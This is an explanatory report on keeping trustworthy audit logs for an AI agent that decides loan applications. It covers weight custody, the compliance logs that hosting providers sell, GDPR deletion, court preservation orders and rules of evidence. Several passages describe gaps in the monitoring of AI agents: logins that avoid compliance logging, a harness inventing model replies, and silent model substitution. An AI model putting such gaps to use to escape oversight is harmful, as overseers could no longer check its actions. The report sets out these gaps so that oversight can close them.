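| Key-release log | Key released to approved software on server 1 on 12 March at 06:00 | Which software could decrypt the weights, and from when | What the software did next, or whether the evidence was forged |
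| Transfers | Backup copy sent to a storage company, which signed a receipt | When another party took custody | What that party did with the copy |
| Deletion | All three copies erased on 30 September, with two employees as witnesses | That the lender erased the known copies | Whether another copy survives |

The lender can connect this record to the agent's log by putting the manifest's hash in each entry's version field. An auditor investigating the refusal at 10:44 on 12 March could then find the matching key release at 06:00. If the approved software also checks every file against the manifest before loading it, the auditor has good evidence of which model refused the loan. Without attestation, the version field contains only what the lender's own harness wrote, and the lender could have run other weights that day.

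The custody record is itself a log that the lender could rewrite, so it needs outside checkpoints as much as the agent's log does.

Deletion entries are the hardest to rely on, because no record can show that a secret copy does not exist. Destroying every copy of the encryption key makes all encrypted copies of the weights unreadable, including any the lender has forgotten, but it doesn't affect weights that someone copied after decryption. Deleting a model also makes disputes harder to resolve, because nobody can then rerun an old case on it. The lender should keep at least one copy for as long as applicants can challenge the model's decisions.

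### Why a hosted customer has to trust the version name

A lender that uses a hosted model receives text and a model name that the hosting provider's software adds to the reply. It doesn't receive the weight files, so it can't hash them. The provider could move some requests to a cheaper, compressed version of the model without changing the name. The provider's stored copies of calls can confirm the wording of a reply but not which weights produced it.

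The lender could send the same 100 test applications every night and compare the answers. This might reveal a large change in the model, but answers also vary by chance, and the test could not identify which version was running.

Another internet draft by Sharif proposes that hosting providers sign each output together with details of the model that produced it. The threats it lists include the silent substitution of weaker models. A provider could still sign false details, but it could not later deny having signed them, which would help the lender if other evidence contradicted those details.

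Attestation could give better evidence if hosting providers offered it to customers. In September 2026, the AI developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that runs a separate copy of its models for each customer. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that even Cohere is not supposed to be able to see the customer's data. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the models, so independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak anything.

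Publishing the software matters because a measurement is only a hash. If auditors can build the program from its public code and get the same hash, they know what the attested program does. To prove the model version as well, the program would have to check the weights against a hash the developer had published or given to an auditor.

A hosting provider that cannot read its customers' prompts cannot keep a readable copy of the model calls, so an auditor would lose one of the few records that the lender did not write. The lender could instead have the attested software send encrypted copies of the calls to the auditor.

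### What the law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must define which attackers they intend to withstand, including outsiders not backed by a state, and insiders.

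The code also asks signatories to keep something close to a custody record, a secure internal register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. It asks them to encrypt the weights and control who can access them. The protection must continue until the developer makes the weights public or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

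California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not prescribe particular measures or require a register of copies. A developer may remove details from the published version for security reasons, but must keep the full version for five years.

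SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. That part of the definition would not require a developer to report stolen weights if the theft had not yet led to death or injury.

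New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repeals the original article and adds a new one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so descriptions of the law from 2025 are out of date. The new article requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and follows California's law closely, so they can probably describe their weight security in much the same way in both states. New York gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

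Illinois's law, also in force from 1 January 2027, goes further in requiring large developers to adopt safeguards against weight theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*).

The EU code and California's law are meant to protect weights from theft and sabotage. They don't entitle the lender to see a developer's custody records or to get proof of which version answered a request. A lender that wants either has to negotiate for it in the contract.

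### Security levels and developers' own reports

RAND, a US research institute, gave developers a common scale for weight security in 2024. Its five levels cover increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs to professional criminals to the most capable states carrying out their highest-priority operations. RAND also advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access.

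Google DeepMind has used these levels in its safety framework to recommend how well it should protect models as they reach certain capabilities. A recommended level is a target and does not show what protection the weights have today.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it reported more than 100 controls, including approval by two people for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second but about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, which gives staff more time to notice the transfer. Anthropic did not expect these measures to stop the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

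Such reports are useful for comparing what developers aim to do. But customers can't verify them, and developers have good reason to withhold details that would help a thief.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

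According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that this order did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts.

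The suspension was temporary, and AWS's data retention rules now cover both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. But customers had no notice of the suspension and no say in it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of their AI systems' users.

If the lender's agent had run on Fable 5, about 500 applications a day would have started to pile up. Anthropic's other models still worked, so the lender could have switched to one quickly, but perhaps without first testing how it judged loan applications. After a switch, an auditor would need the log's version field to tell the two models' decisions apart. The lender also could not have rerun an earlier case on Fable 5 while the model was off.

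A lender with open weights on its own machines could have kept its agent running because no outside company could switch the model off, although a government could still have made using it illegal. Encrypted weights would have given the lender much less independence. Under a scheme like OPAQUE's, the government could order the developer or custodian to stop renewing permission, and the model on the lender's own servers would have to shut down when its current permission expired.

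## What hosting providers' paid plans record and export

Many hosting providers sell a compliance tier, a paid plan or add-on that includes audit logs, their export or longer retention. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their most detailed logs for people using the companies' own apps. The lender's agent instead uses an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. For API customers, both companies' audit logs mainly record administration, such as who created a key or changed a setting, so they give the lender little outside record of its agent's decisions.

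### Anthropic

Anthropic's Compliance API lets a customer's software download records. Most customers have access to its Activity Feed, which lists events such as sign-ins, file uploads and new keys. Anthropic extended the feed to API customers on 30 March 2026, according to its *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026), but the feed omits everything the customer sends to the model and everything the model does. If the lender used Claude, the feed could show that a developer created an API key on 2 February, but not the 500 applications a day that the agent then handled with it. Buying the Enterprise plan as well would not change this, because the Compliance API excludes the text of API traffic for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*.

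The Enterprise plan does add transcripts of sessions in Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the transcripts of Claude Code sessions on users' computers to 11 August 2026. Anthropic first offered them as a beta, described in its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Coverage of both products is now stable, while coverage of the Chrome extension and the Google Docs add-in is still in beta.

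A transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. For sessions on users' computers, it also names the model that produced each reply. The omissions listed in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* include the model's reasoning, images and, for sessions on users' computers, the system prompt (the standing instructions an app sends with each request). By default, the service cuts off each tool input and each piece of text in a result after 10,000 bytes. To read a long credit report, a reviewer has to request a higher limit, up to about a megabyte.

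Anthropic records sessions that run on users' computers as their requests reach its servers, so it acts as a second writer. It also checks the conversation history that the app sends with later requests. If it cannot match a reply in that history to one it captured, it marks the reply as unverified in the transcript. This could expose a harness that invents a reply and sends it back to the model. A harness that put the invented reply only in its own log would pass the check, and an auditor would have to compare that log with the transcript to find it.

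Enterprise customers can also export 180 days of audit events as a CSV file. Anthropic emails the owner who requested it a link that works for 24 hours. The file identifies chats by number and omits their titles and text. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes this export as "significantly narrower" than the Compliance API and recommends the API for regular use.

Cowork and Claude Code can also stream telemetry, a running feed of events, to a server the customer runs, but only after an administrator enters the server's address. The telemetry includes details missing from the transcripts, such as the agent's working folder and the session's cost. It usually includes only a shortened version of each tool call and the size of the result, not the result's text. The transcripts and telemetry share user identifiers, so a customer that collects both can check one against the other.

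Anthropic's *Compliance API* for Claude for Government describes a separate version for US government agencies. It is available by default but covers only administrative events, with no conversation text.

### OpenAI

OpenAI divides its customers in much the same way. Its *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes an "immutable record of administrative activity" that API customers have to switch on. The record covers keys, users, projects and settings, but not requests to the model or its replies. OpenAI keeps these logs for as long as it can but doesn't guarantee a retention period, and it advises customers with their own retention rules to export copies.

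Customers on the ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu plans get much more. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI updated *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) to introduce downloadable log files, each covering a fixed period. Elastic, whose software collects these files, says they include conversations, tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the runs and outside connections of agents that customers build inside ChatGPT. If the lender had built its loan agent inside ChatGPT, these logs could record many of the agent's actions.

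Cribl, which sells a similar collector, offers API organisations only two of the log types, both about connected apps. A sample command in OpenAI's download guide (2025) requests a third type, sign-in events, for an API organisation. Either way, API organisations do not get the log of conversation messages.

OpenAI keeps the Enterprise log files for 30 days, so a customer that wants a longer record must download them continuously and maintain the program that does this. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released a new log of conversations and scheduled the old download route for removal on 5 June. If a customer missed the notice, its program could have stopped archiving conversations on 5 June while still downloading its other logs.

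### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft includes records of its Copilot assistants, and of agents built with its tools, in the standard level of its audit product, Purview. According to Microsoft, a record can contain the agent's identifier and version, the model's name and version, and every file Copilot opened to answer a request. The record identifies the prompt and reply by number but omits their text, which staff can read in a separate Microsoft tool.

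Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for managing agents, for $15 per user per month, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Agent 365 Goes Live as Company Unveils E7 Suite* (2026). Even without Agent 365, an ordinary Microsoft cloud subscription includes audit logs of agent activity, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026). For agents managed in Agent 365, Microsoft supports auditing of their exchanges with people, tools and other agents.

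The standard level keeps records for 180 days, which is one to four days short of the six months the AI Act requires. The premium level keeps records from Microsoft's email, file-sharing and sign-in services for a year. It keeps other records, including those about AI, for 180 days unless the customer sets a longer period. Keeping them for ten years requires an additional licence for each user.

Google Cloud always records administrative changes and keeps those records for 400 days at no charge. For most services, the customer has to turn on the log of who read or changed data. Google keeps that log for 30 days by default. Another setting saves prompts and replies to the customer's own database. It can save every request or a sample, but a 10% sample would miss most steps of most loan applications.

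Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, records administrative events automatically and shows customers the last 90 days for free. Calls through AWS's agent gateway count as "data events", which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns on logging for them. At AWS's long-standing price of $0.10 per 100,000 events, the lender would pay less than $2, plus storage, to log 1.83 million calls, which is how many actions its agent takes in six months. Prompts and replies on Bedrock go into a separate log, which is also optional.

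| Log | Plan and published price | What it records | How long the hosting provider keeps it | Export | Signed or chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Activity Feed | Enterprise and eligible API customers; no separate price | Administrative events and file activity | Six years | API | No |
| Anthropic session transcripts | Enterprise; no separate price | Prompts, replies and tool calls in Anthropic's apps | Six years by default on users' computers; no default period for cloud sessions | API | No |
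| OpenAI API audit log | API customers; no separate price | Administrative events | No guaranteed period | API | No signatures described |
| OpenAI compliance logs | ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu; price from the sales team | Conversations, Codex tool calls and agents' runs | 30 days | Log files | No signatures described |
| Microsoft Purview, standard | Included in subscriptions; other companies' AI apps cost $15 per million records | Use of Copilot and agents, with files opened | 180 days | CSV or API | No signatures described |
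| Microsoft Purview, premium | Included in E5 licences; ten-year retention costs extra | The same, with some extra details | 180 days or one year by default, up to ten years | CSV or a faster API | No signatures described |
| Google Cloud audit logs | Cloud account; administrative log free, others charged by volume | Administrative events; data access and prompts are optional | 400 days for administrative events, 30 days by default for others | Customer's own storage or API | No signatures described |
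| AWS CloudTrail | Cloud account; $0.10 per 100,000 data events | Administrative events; agent gateway calls are optional | 90 days, or as long as the customer stores its copy | Files in the customer's storage | Yes, if switched on |

AWS offers the strongest protection against later edits. If the customer switches on validation, CloudTrail delivers a signed digest file every hour that lists the hash of each log file and includes the previous digest's signature. The lender could not forge these signatures because AWS holds the private key. AWS produces a digest even for an hour without activity, so a missing one would be noticeable. But the digests cover only events that the customer chose to log, and not Bedrock's separate log of prompts and replies.

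OpenAI calls its log files "immutable", which means only that nobody can change them while OpenAI holds them. The download guide includes no step for checking a signature or hash, so an employee at the lender could edit a downloaded copy. After 30 days, the platform would no longer have the original to compare it with.

### Gaps in the logs

An employee's choice of login can determine whether an agent's work is logged. Anthropic captures Claude Code sessions on a user's computer for its Compliance API if the employee signs in with an Enterprise account, but not if the employee uses an API key or runs Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. According to OpenAI's *Governance*, Codex compliance logs cover people who sign in through ChatGPT but not those who use an API key. An employee could therefore keep a coding agent's work out of the compliance log without tampering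 with anything. To prevent this, the lender would have to control who can create API keys and block personal ones on its network.

Even a full transcript can omit what happened on the employee's computer, because Anthropic sees only what reaches its servers. Suppose an analyst asks Claude Code to write and run a program that emails 30 applicants. The transcript would contain the program's code and any output it returned. If that output was only "done", the transcript would not show which emails went out.

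Customers also cannot buy past records. Anthropic's Activity Feed begins when the customer first switches on the Compliance API, and any activity while it is off is lost. The feed records who switched it off and when, so an auditor would see the gap. Once an API customer has switched on OpenAI's audit log, the customer's administrators cannot switch it off without contacting OpenAI. Microsoft's standard audit log is on by default, but ten-year retention does not apply to records from before the customer set up that retention.

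It is also hard to show that an export is complete. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* states that the company's lists come without a total count or a checksum, a value for verifying that data is intact. New events can take up to a minute to appear, so if the lender's program collects everything up to 10:00 and starts its next search at 10:00, it may permanently miss an event from 09:59:50. Anthropic recommends leaving a delay, overlapping the searches and removing duplicates.

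Anthropic also advises customers to log where each export started and ended, how many records it contained and when it ran. For chain of custody, it recommends storing each record with a hash and the query that fetched it. This is good practice, but the customer produces all of this information, so an outsider cannot use it to confirm that nothing is missing.

An auditor could check the export more strongly by repeating it with a separate read-only key and comparing the results. This would be possible for up to six years with the Activity Feed, but only for 30 days with OpenAI's Enterprise logs. Each use of the Compliance API also creates an event in the Activity Feed, so the auditor could see which other keys had read the data.

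API customers may still be able to retrieve the developer's stored copies of individual model calls, as Dai and colleagues did. Those copies can have gaps, and they don't replace an audit log with a known retention period.

### Microsoft's paid logs and the 2023 intrusion

In June 2023, security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to employees' mailboxes. They had set up an alert based on a record called MailItemsAccessed, which shows when someone opens an email. Microsoft provided that record only to customers who paid for its premium audit level, as the department had.

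Microsoft linked the attackers to China. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge login tokens, and had been reading email since at least mid-May. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the intrusion, counted 22 affected organisations and more than 500 affected people. Organisations on the standard level had no comparable record of which emails the attackers had opened, and depended on Microsoft to tell them about the intrusion.

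Senator Ron Wyden compared Microsoft's pricing to selling a car and charging extra for the seat belts. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also argued that customers should not have to pay more for logs they need to investigate an attack. On 19 July 2023, after working with CISA, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard retention period from 90 days to 180 for records created since 17 October 2023.

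Microsoft did not extend the new records to all US federal agencies until February 2024. In April 2024, the Board recommended that cloud companies include a minimum standard of audit logging in their services at no extra charge.

Of the two changes, the extra records would have helped more in this case. The State Department discovered the intrusion about a month after the earliest known access, well within the old 90-day retention period. Organisations on the standard level lacked the right kind of record, so longer retention would not have helped them. Similarly, six years of Anthropic's Activity Feed could not show why the lender's agent refused an applicant, because the feed also lacks the right kind of record.

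### Should logs cost extra?

Hosting providers have to recover the cost of storing logs, protecting the personal data in them, making them searchable and helping customers use them. Many customers will never open their logs, and if every customer gets logs at no extra charge, those customers help pay for a service they don't use. Some customers also don't want the hosting provider to keep their prompts.

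Microsoft's prices suggest that basic logging is cheap and that most of the expense is in reviewing what the logs contain, though prices are not the same as costs. *New Purview pricing options for protecting AI apps and agents* (RudraMitra, 2025) listed audit records for other companies' AI apps at $15 per million. Software that screens messages for breaches of company policy cost $300 or $500 per million text records, depending on the version. If each of the lender's actions produced one record, six months of audit records would cost about $27, and screening the same number of text records would cost at least $549.

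Raw storage is cheap too. If each action came with 50 kilobytes of text, six months of the lender's logs would total about 92 gigabytes. At roughly two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $2 a month. A hosting provider can reasonably charge for search, screening, support and very long retention, but storage costs alone do not justify withholding basic records from customers on cheaper plans.

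Customers may also need logs to detect a hosting provider's own mistakes. In the 2023 intrusion, the attackers had one of Microsoft's keys, but only customers who paid Microsoft extra had the logs that exposed the attack. If a provider charges extra for detailed logs, fewer customers can spot such failures, and the provider earns more from those who can.

Charging for better logs also leaves the choice of log to the operator, even though other people may depend on it. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan has no say in which plan the lender bought. The lender may not realise it needs a better log until the applicant complains, and upgrading then will not recover the missing records.

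A sensible minimum would include administrative events, a record of each agent action and a way to export both, all at no extra charge. Customers should decide whether the hosting provider also keeps the full text, because that text may include payslips and medical records. Microsoft comes fairly close to this for agents built with its own tools. No Anthropic or OpenAI plan has compliance tools that include a log of actions by agents built on the company's API.

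## Retention, deletion and handing logs to auditors and courts

An append-only log keeps every entry, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The lender therefore needs a way to delete an applicant's data without breaking the log.

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the lender may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (minimisation) and keep it only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). Agents make minimisation harder because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. A log that stores each model call in full could contain the same payslip a dozen times for one application.

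Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example once a company no longer needs it. The right does not cover data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The lender could keep its record of a refusal during any minimum retention period, and probably until the applicant can no longer sue. It would struggle to justify keeping a dozen copies of the payslip for that long.

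Applicants can also have wrong data corrected. If the bureau sent the history of someone with the same name, the lender should add an entry with the right score and leave the old entry in place, because the wrong score explains the refusal.

The log also records employees' work. If a loan officer approves some of the agent's decisions, the timestamps show when the officer was working and how long each case took. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer had monitored his messages. The court told national courts to check whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method was available.

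Applicants and employees can have competing interests in the same log entry. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, a customer asked which employees had looked at their data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could learn when and why the employees had looked, but not their names, unless the customer needed the names to exercise GDPR rights. Even then, a court would have to weigh the employees' rights. The lender could prepare for such requests by logging staff numbers instead of names and letting only a few people match numbers to names. It should also keep managers from using the audit log for performance reviews.

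### Deleting data without breaking the chain

The usual solution is to keep personal data outside the hash chain and put only a hash inside it. For the bureau's report on application A-20931, it could work like this:

1. The harness creates an encryption key for that application alone, encrypts the report and saves it in a separate store.
2. It hashes the encrypted file and writes the hash in the log entry.
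3. The entry joins the chain, and the next checkpoint goes to an outside auditor.
4. When the retention period ends, the lender destroys the key and deletes the file.
5. The harness adds an entry with the date of the deletion and the policy that required it.

The chain still verifies because no existing entry has changed, but nobody can read the report again. An applicant who sues later loses that evidence as well.

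The lender destroys the key because copies of the file may survive in backups, or in write-once storage that it cannot erase yet. NIST recognises this technique as "cryptographic erase". As with encrypted model weights, destroying the key does not affect copies that someone saved unencrypted. It also does not affect copies held by the bureau or the model's developer.

Hashing the encrypted file also avoids the guessing problem with short values such as credit scores. But with some common encryption methods, a dishonest lender could construct a file that decrypts to one report with one key and a different report with another. Recording a hash of the key in the same entry prevents this.

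Brömme recommends a similar split, in which the company keeps prompts and transcripts in its own storage and stores only hashes outside it. Brömme would store individual hashes only for high-risk events, partly because recording everything increases the privacy risk.

Under Emirdag's draft, the operator redacts a single field by removing the sensitive value before signing the record and leaving a redaction receipt. The receipt gives the field's location, a hash of the original value, the policy behind the redaction and the time. The evidence custodian must reject a record of a credit decision that has no receipt. If the credit bureau later confirms a score of 640, an auditor can hash that number and compare it with the receipt. Because the score is short and hashed alone, other readers of the receipt could guess it by hashing possible scores.

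Receipts keep data out of a record but don't help delete data already in it. The draft leaves erasure to the custodian, yet forbids the custodian to delete any record it has accepted. The chain's hashes are in a header separate from the record's content, so an auditor could still check the links and numbering if the custodian discarded the content. It is unclear whether the draft would allow this. The header would still show which agent acted and when.

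### When a hash is still personal data

Data counts as personal under the GDPR if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In a 2019 paper on hashing, Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor treated hashes of personal data as generally still personal data. A company that wants to call a hash anonymous has to analyse the risk of re-identification, including whether anyone still has the keys or other information that links the hash to a person.

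Whether coded data counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU banking agency had given the accounting firm Deloitte comments marked with codes instead of names. The agency could match the codes to names. The Court of Justice held that coded data is not personal data for everyone in every case, because the recipient may have no reasonable way to identify the people.

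By that reasoning, a hash in the lender's log is personal data for the lender while it keeps the applicant's file. A nightly checkpoint is almost certainly not personal data for the outside auditor, because a single 32-byte value covers thousands of entries. The classification is less clear for a custodian that holds application numbers and hashed scores, since it could guess the scores but might not be able to link them to names.

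Once the lender has destroyed the file and the key, the remaining hash is probably anonymous, but the rest of the log entry may still identify the applicant. If the lender's customer database still links A-20931 to a name, the entry shows that this person applied for a loan on 12 March. Full erasure would also require removing that link.

### The order that stopped OpenAI deleting data

A court can also forbid deletion. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that the models reproduced their articles. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the data of users who had requested deletion.

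On 13 May 2025, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. A district judge left the order in place in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and ordinary API customers. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. API customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI never stores their prompts and replies.

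If the lender had used OpenAI's ordinary API that summer, applicants' payslips could have stayed on OpenAI's servers long after the usual 30 days, even if the lender had promised applicants to delete them sooner. The lender probably could not have used the retained data as evidence, because OpenAI let only a small legal and security team see it. A Zero Data Retention agreement would have prevented this retention, but would have left the lender's own log as the only record of the model calls.

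The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which both sides had agreed to, ended the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had listed, wherever the requests came from.

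The two sides dispute whether OpenAI obeyed. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of publishers suing OpenAI, allege that it kept deleting conversations after the order. They also allege that since the lawsuit began it has destroyed nearly all its API logs and compressed tens of billions of conversations so that nobody could search them. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Whoever is right, a preservation plan should keep logs searchable as well as prevent their deletion.

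### Handing over the log

Suppose a regulator asks the lender in June for the log behind the March refusal. The lender could hand it over as follows:

1. Agree the scope in writing with the regulator: which agents, dates, time zone and related logs, and what the lender may redact.
2. Suspend scheduled deletion for everything in scope, including the destruction of encryption keys.
3. Export the entries in their original format with a second person present, and hash the exported file immediately. Send the hash separately from the file.
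4. Record who hands the file to whom, when and how. Each recipient hashes it again and confirms the match.
5. Supply the public signing keys, a description of the log format and the decryption keys for documents in scope. The regulator gets the checkpoints directly from whoever holds them.
6. The regulator, or an expert it chooses, verifies the file with software the lender did not supply, and works on a copy.

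Redaction belongs in the first step because it can ruin the evidence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reported that the same court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified conversations, and that a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI's first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later.

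Only about 20 of the day's 10,000 entries concern this applicant, so handing over the full log would create a privacy problem for the lender. The lender can instead supply the hashes for the whole day and readable content for those 20 entries, which is enough to verify the chain. But the regulator then relies on the lender's labels to identify the relevant entries. If the harness had filed a second bureau query under another application, the regulator would not see it. Letting an inspector read the remaining entries on the lender's premises would reduce that risk.

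A short custody form for this export might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Complaint about application A-20931 |
| Scope | loan-agent-03, 12 March 2026, 00:00 to 24:00 UTC. Entries 83,741 to 93,740, with readable content for 20 |
| Collection | 22 June 2026, 09:15 UTC, by the log administrator, with an internal auditor present |
| File | a20931-export.zip, SHA-256 d27a…4e |
| Verification material | Signing key 2026-A. Checkpoint for the end of 12 March, from the outside auditor |
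| Transfer | 22 June, 11:00 UTC, log administrator to regulator by encrypted upload. Regulator confirmed the hash at 11:20 |
| Result | 24 June: signatures and chain valid, last hash matches the checkpoint |
| Known gaps | Six queries in the bureau's log have no matching entry |
| Deletion hold | From 19 June until the regulator closes the case |

The file's hash protects the export only from 22 June onwards. Before that, the log was on the lender's own server for three months, and the regulator has to rely on the outside checkpoint for that period.

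### How courts treat the log

In a US federal court, whoever offers the log as evidence must first show that it is authentic. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims. One way to meet this standard is to describe the system that made the log and show that it produces accurate results.

Since 2017, a party has often been able to submit a written certificate from a qualified person instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which experts usually verify by comparing hashes. The lender could use Rule 902(13) for the harness log and Rule 902(14) for the exported copy. It must notify the other side, which can challenge the certificates.

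The rule against hearsay restricts the use of out-of-court statements as evidence that what they state is true. It applies to statements by people, so automatic entries such as timestamps usually fall outside it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI output either, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

A loan officer's note in the log is a person's statement, so the lender would need a hearsay exception to use it. Rule 803(6) allows business records that someone with knowledge made around the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business. The judge can still exclude them if the other side shows that the source or method is untrustworthy. Notes written during each case fit this rule much better than a summary the lender commissioned after the complaint. An applicant suing the lender can get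 the notes admitted more easily, because a company's own statements are generally admissible against it.

An entry can satisfy all of these rules and still be false. For example, a score that the harness recorded wrongly could still have both certificates in order. Furman likewise notes that certification under Rule 902(13) establishes authenticity but "does not assure reliability".

A proposed Rule 707 would directly address the reliability of AI output that amounts to expert opinion but is offered without an expert witness. It would cover, for example, the agent's conclusion that the applicant was likely to default, if a party offered it to prove that likelihood. It would probably not cover an entry recording that the agent sent an email at 10:44. The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. Under its explanatory note, judges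 should look at which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A lender with a poor log could therefore find it harder to use its agent's conclusions as evidence.

The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

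The committee also has a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item would need some evidence, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. A log that did not match its outside checkpoint might help support such a claim. But the draft would not cover manual edits, such as an employee changing 640 to 540.

German civil courts have fewer rules about which evidence they may hear, and judges generally decide how much weight to give it. The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, adds some presumptions. If a company with supervised "qualified" status timestamps the lender's latest chain hash, the court presumes that the time is right and the timestamped data has not changed, unless the other side proves otherwise. Amendments adopted in 2024 create a similar presumption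 for the order and integrity of records in a qualified electronic ledger.

The lender's own signatures don't get these presumptions unless they meet the same "qualified" standard, although a court can't reject them just because they are electronic. Adding a qualified timestamp to the nightly checkpoint would therefore be a cheap way to strengthen the log in a European dispute.

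## Keeping logs oneself or relying on a hosting provider

The lender has three main options for its agent's log. It can capture and store the log itself, export a log recorded by its hosting provider, or deposit the log or its checkpoints with an evidence custodian, an independent party that holds them for others to verify.

| Question | Lender's own log | Hosting provider's log | Evidence custodian |
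|---|---|---|---|
| Who could rewrite it unnoticed? | The lender | The hosting provider, and the lender once it holds an unsigned export | The lender before it submits an entry or checkpoint, or both parties together afterwards |
| Who could leave things out? | The lender | The hosting provider, and the lender by using a route the provider doesn't log | The lender, which decides what to submit |
| Who can read it? | The lender | Both | Both, or only the lender if the custodian holds just checkpoints |
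| What survives an outage or the end of the contract? | Whatever the lender has backed up | Whatever the lender has exported | The custodian's copy if the contract protects it, or only fingerprints |
| Whom can a court order to produce it? | The lender | Either | Either, though a custodian with only checkpoints has no readable log |
| Who answers to the regulator? | The lender | The lender | The lender |

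The lender is responsible for the agent's decisions under all three. US brokerages are likewise responsible for records kept by an outside firm. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2022) that a brokerage breaks Rule 17a-4 if its outside record-keeper wrongly deletes its records.

### The lender keeps its own log

The main argument for this arrangement is control. AGLedger, a signed log that companies run on their own machines, is advertised with the line "you hold the database, the keys and the records", and it can run without an internet connection. The lender's own log also contains context that only the harness has, and the lender keeps the log if it changes model developers.

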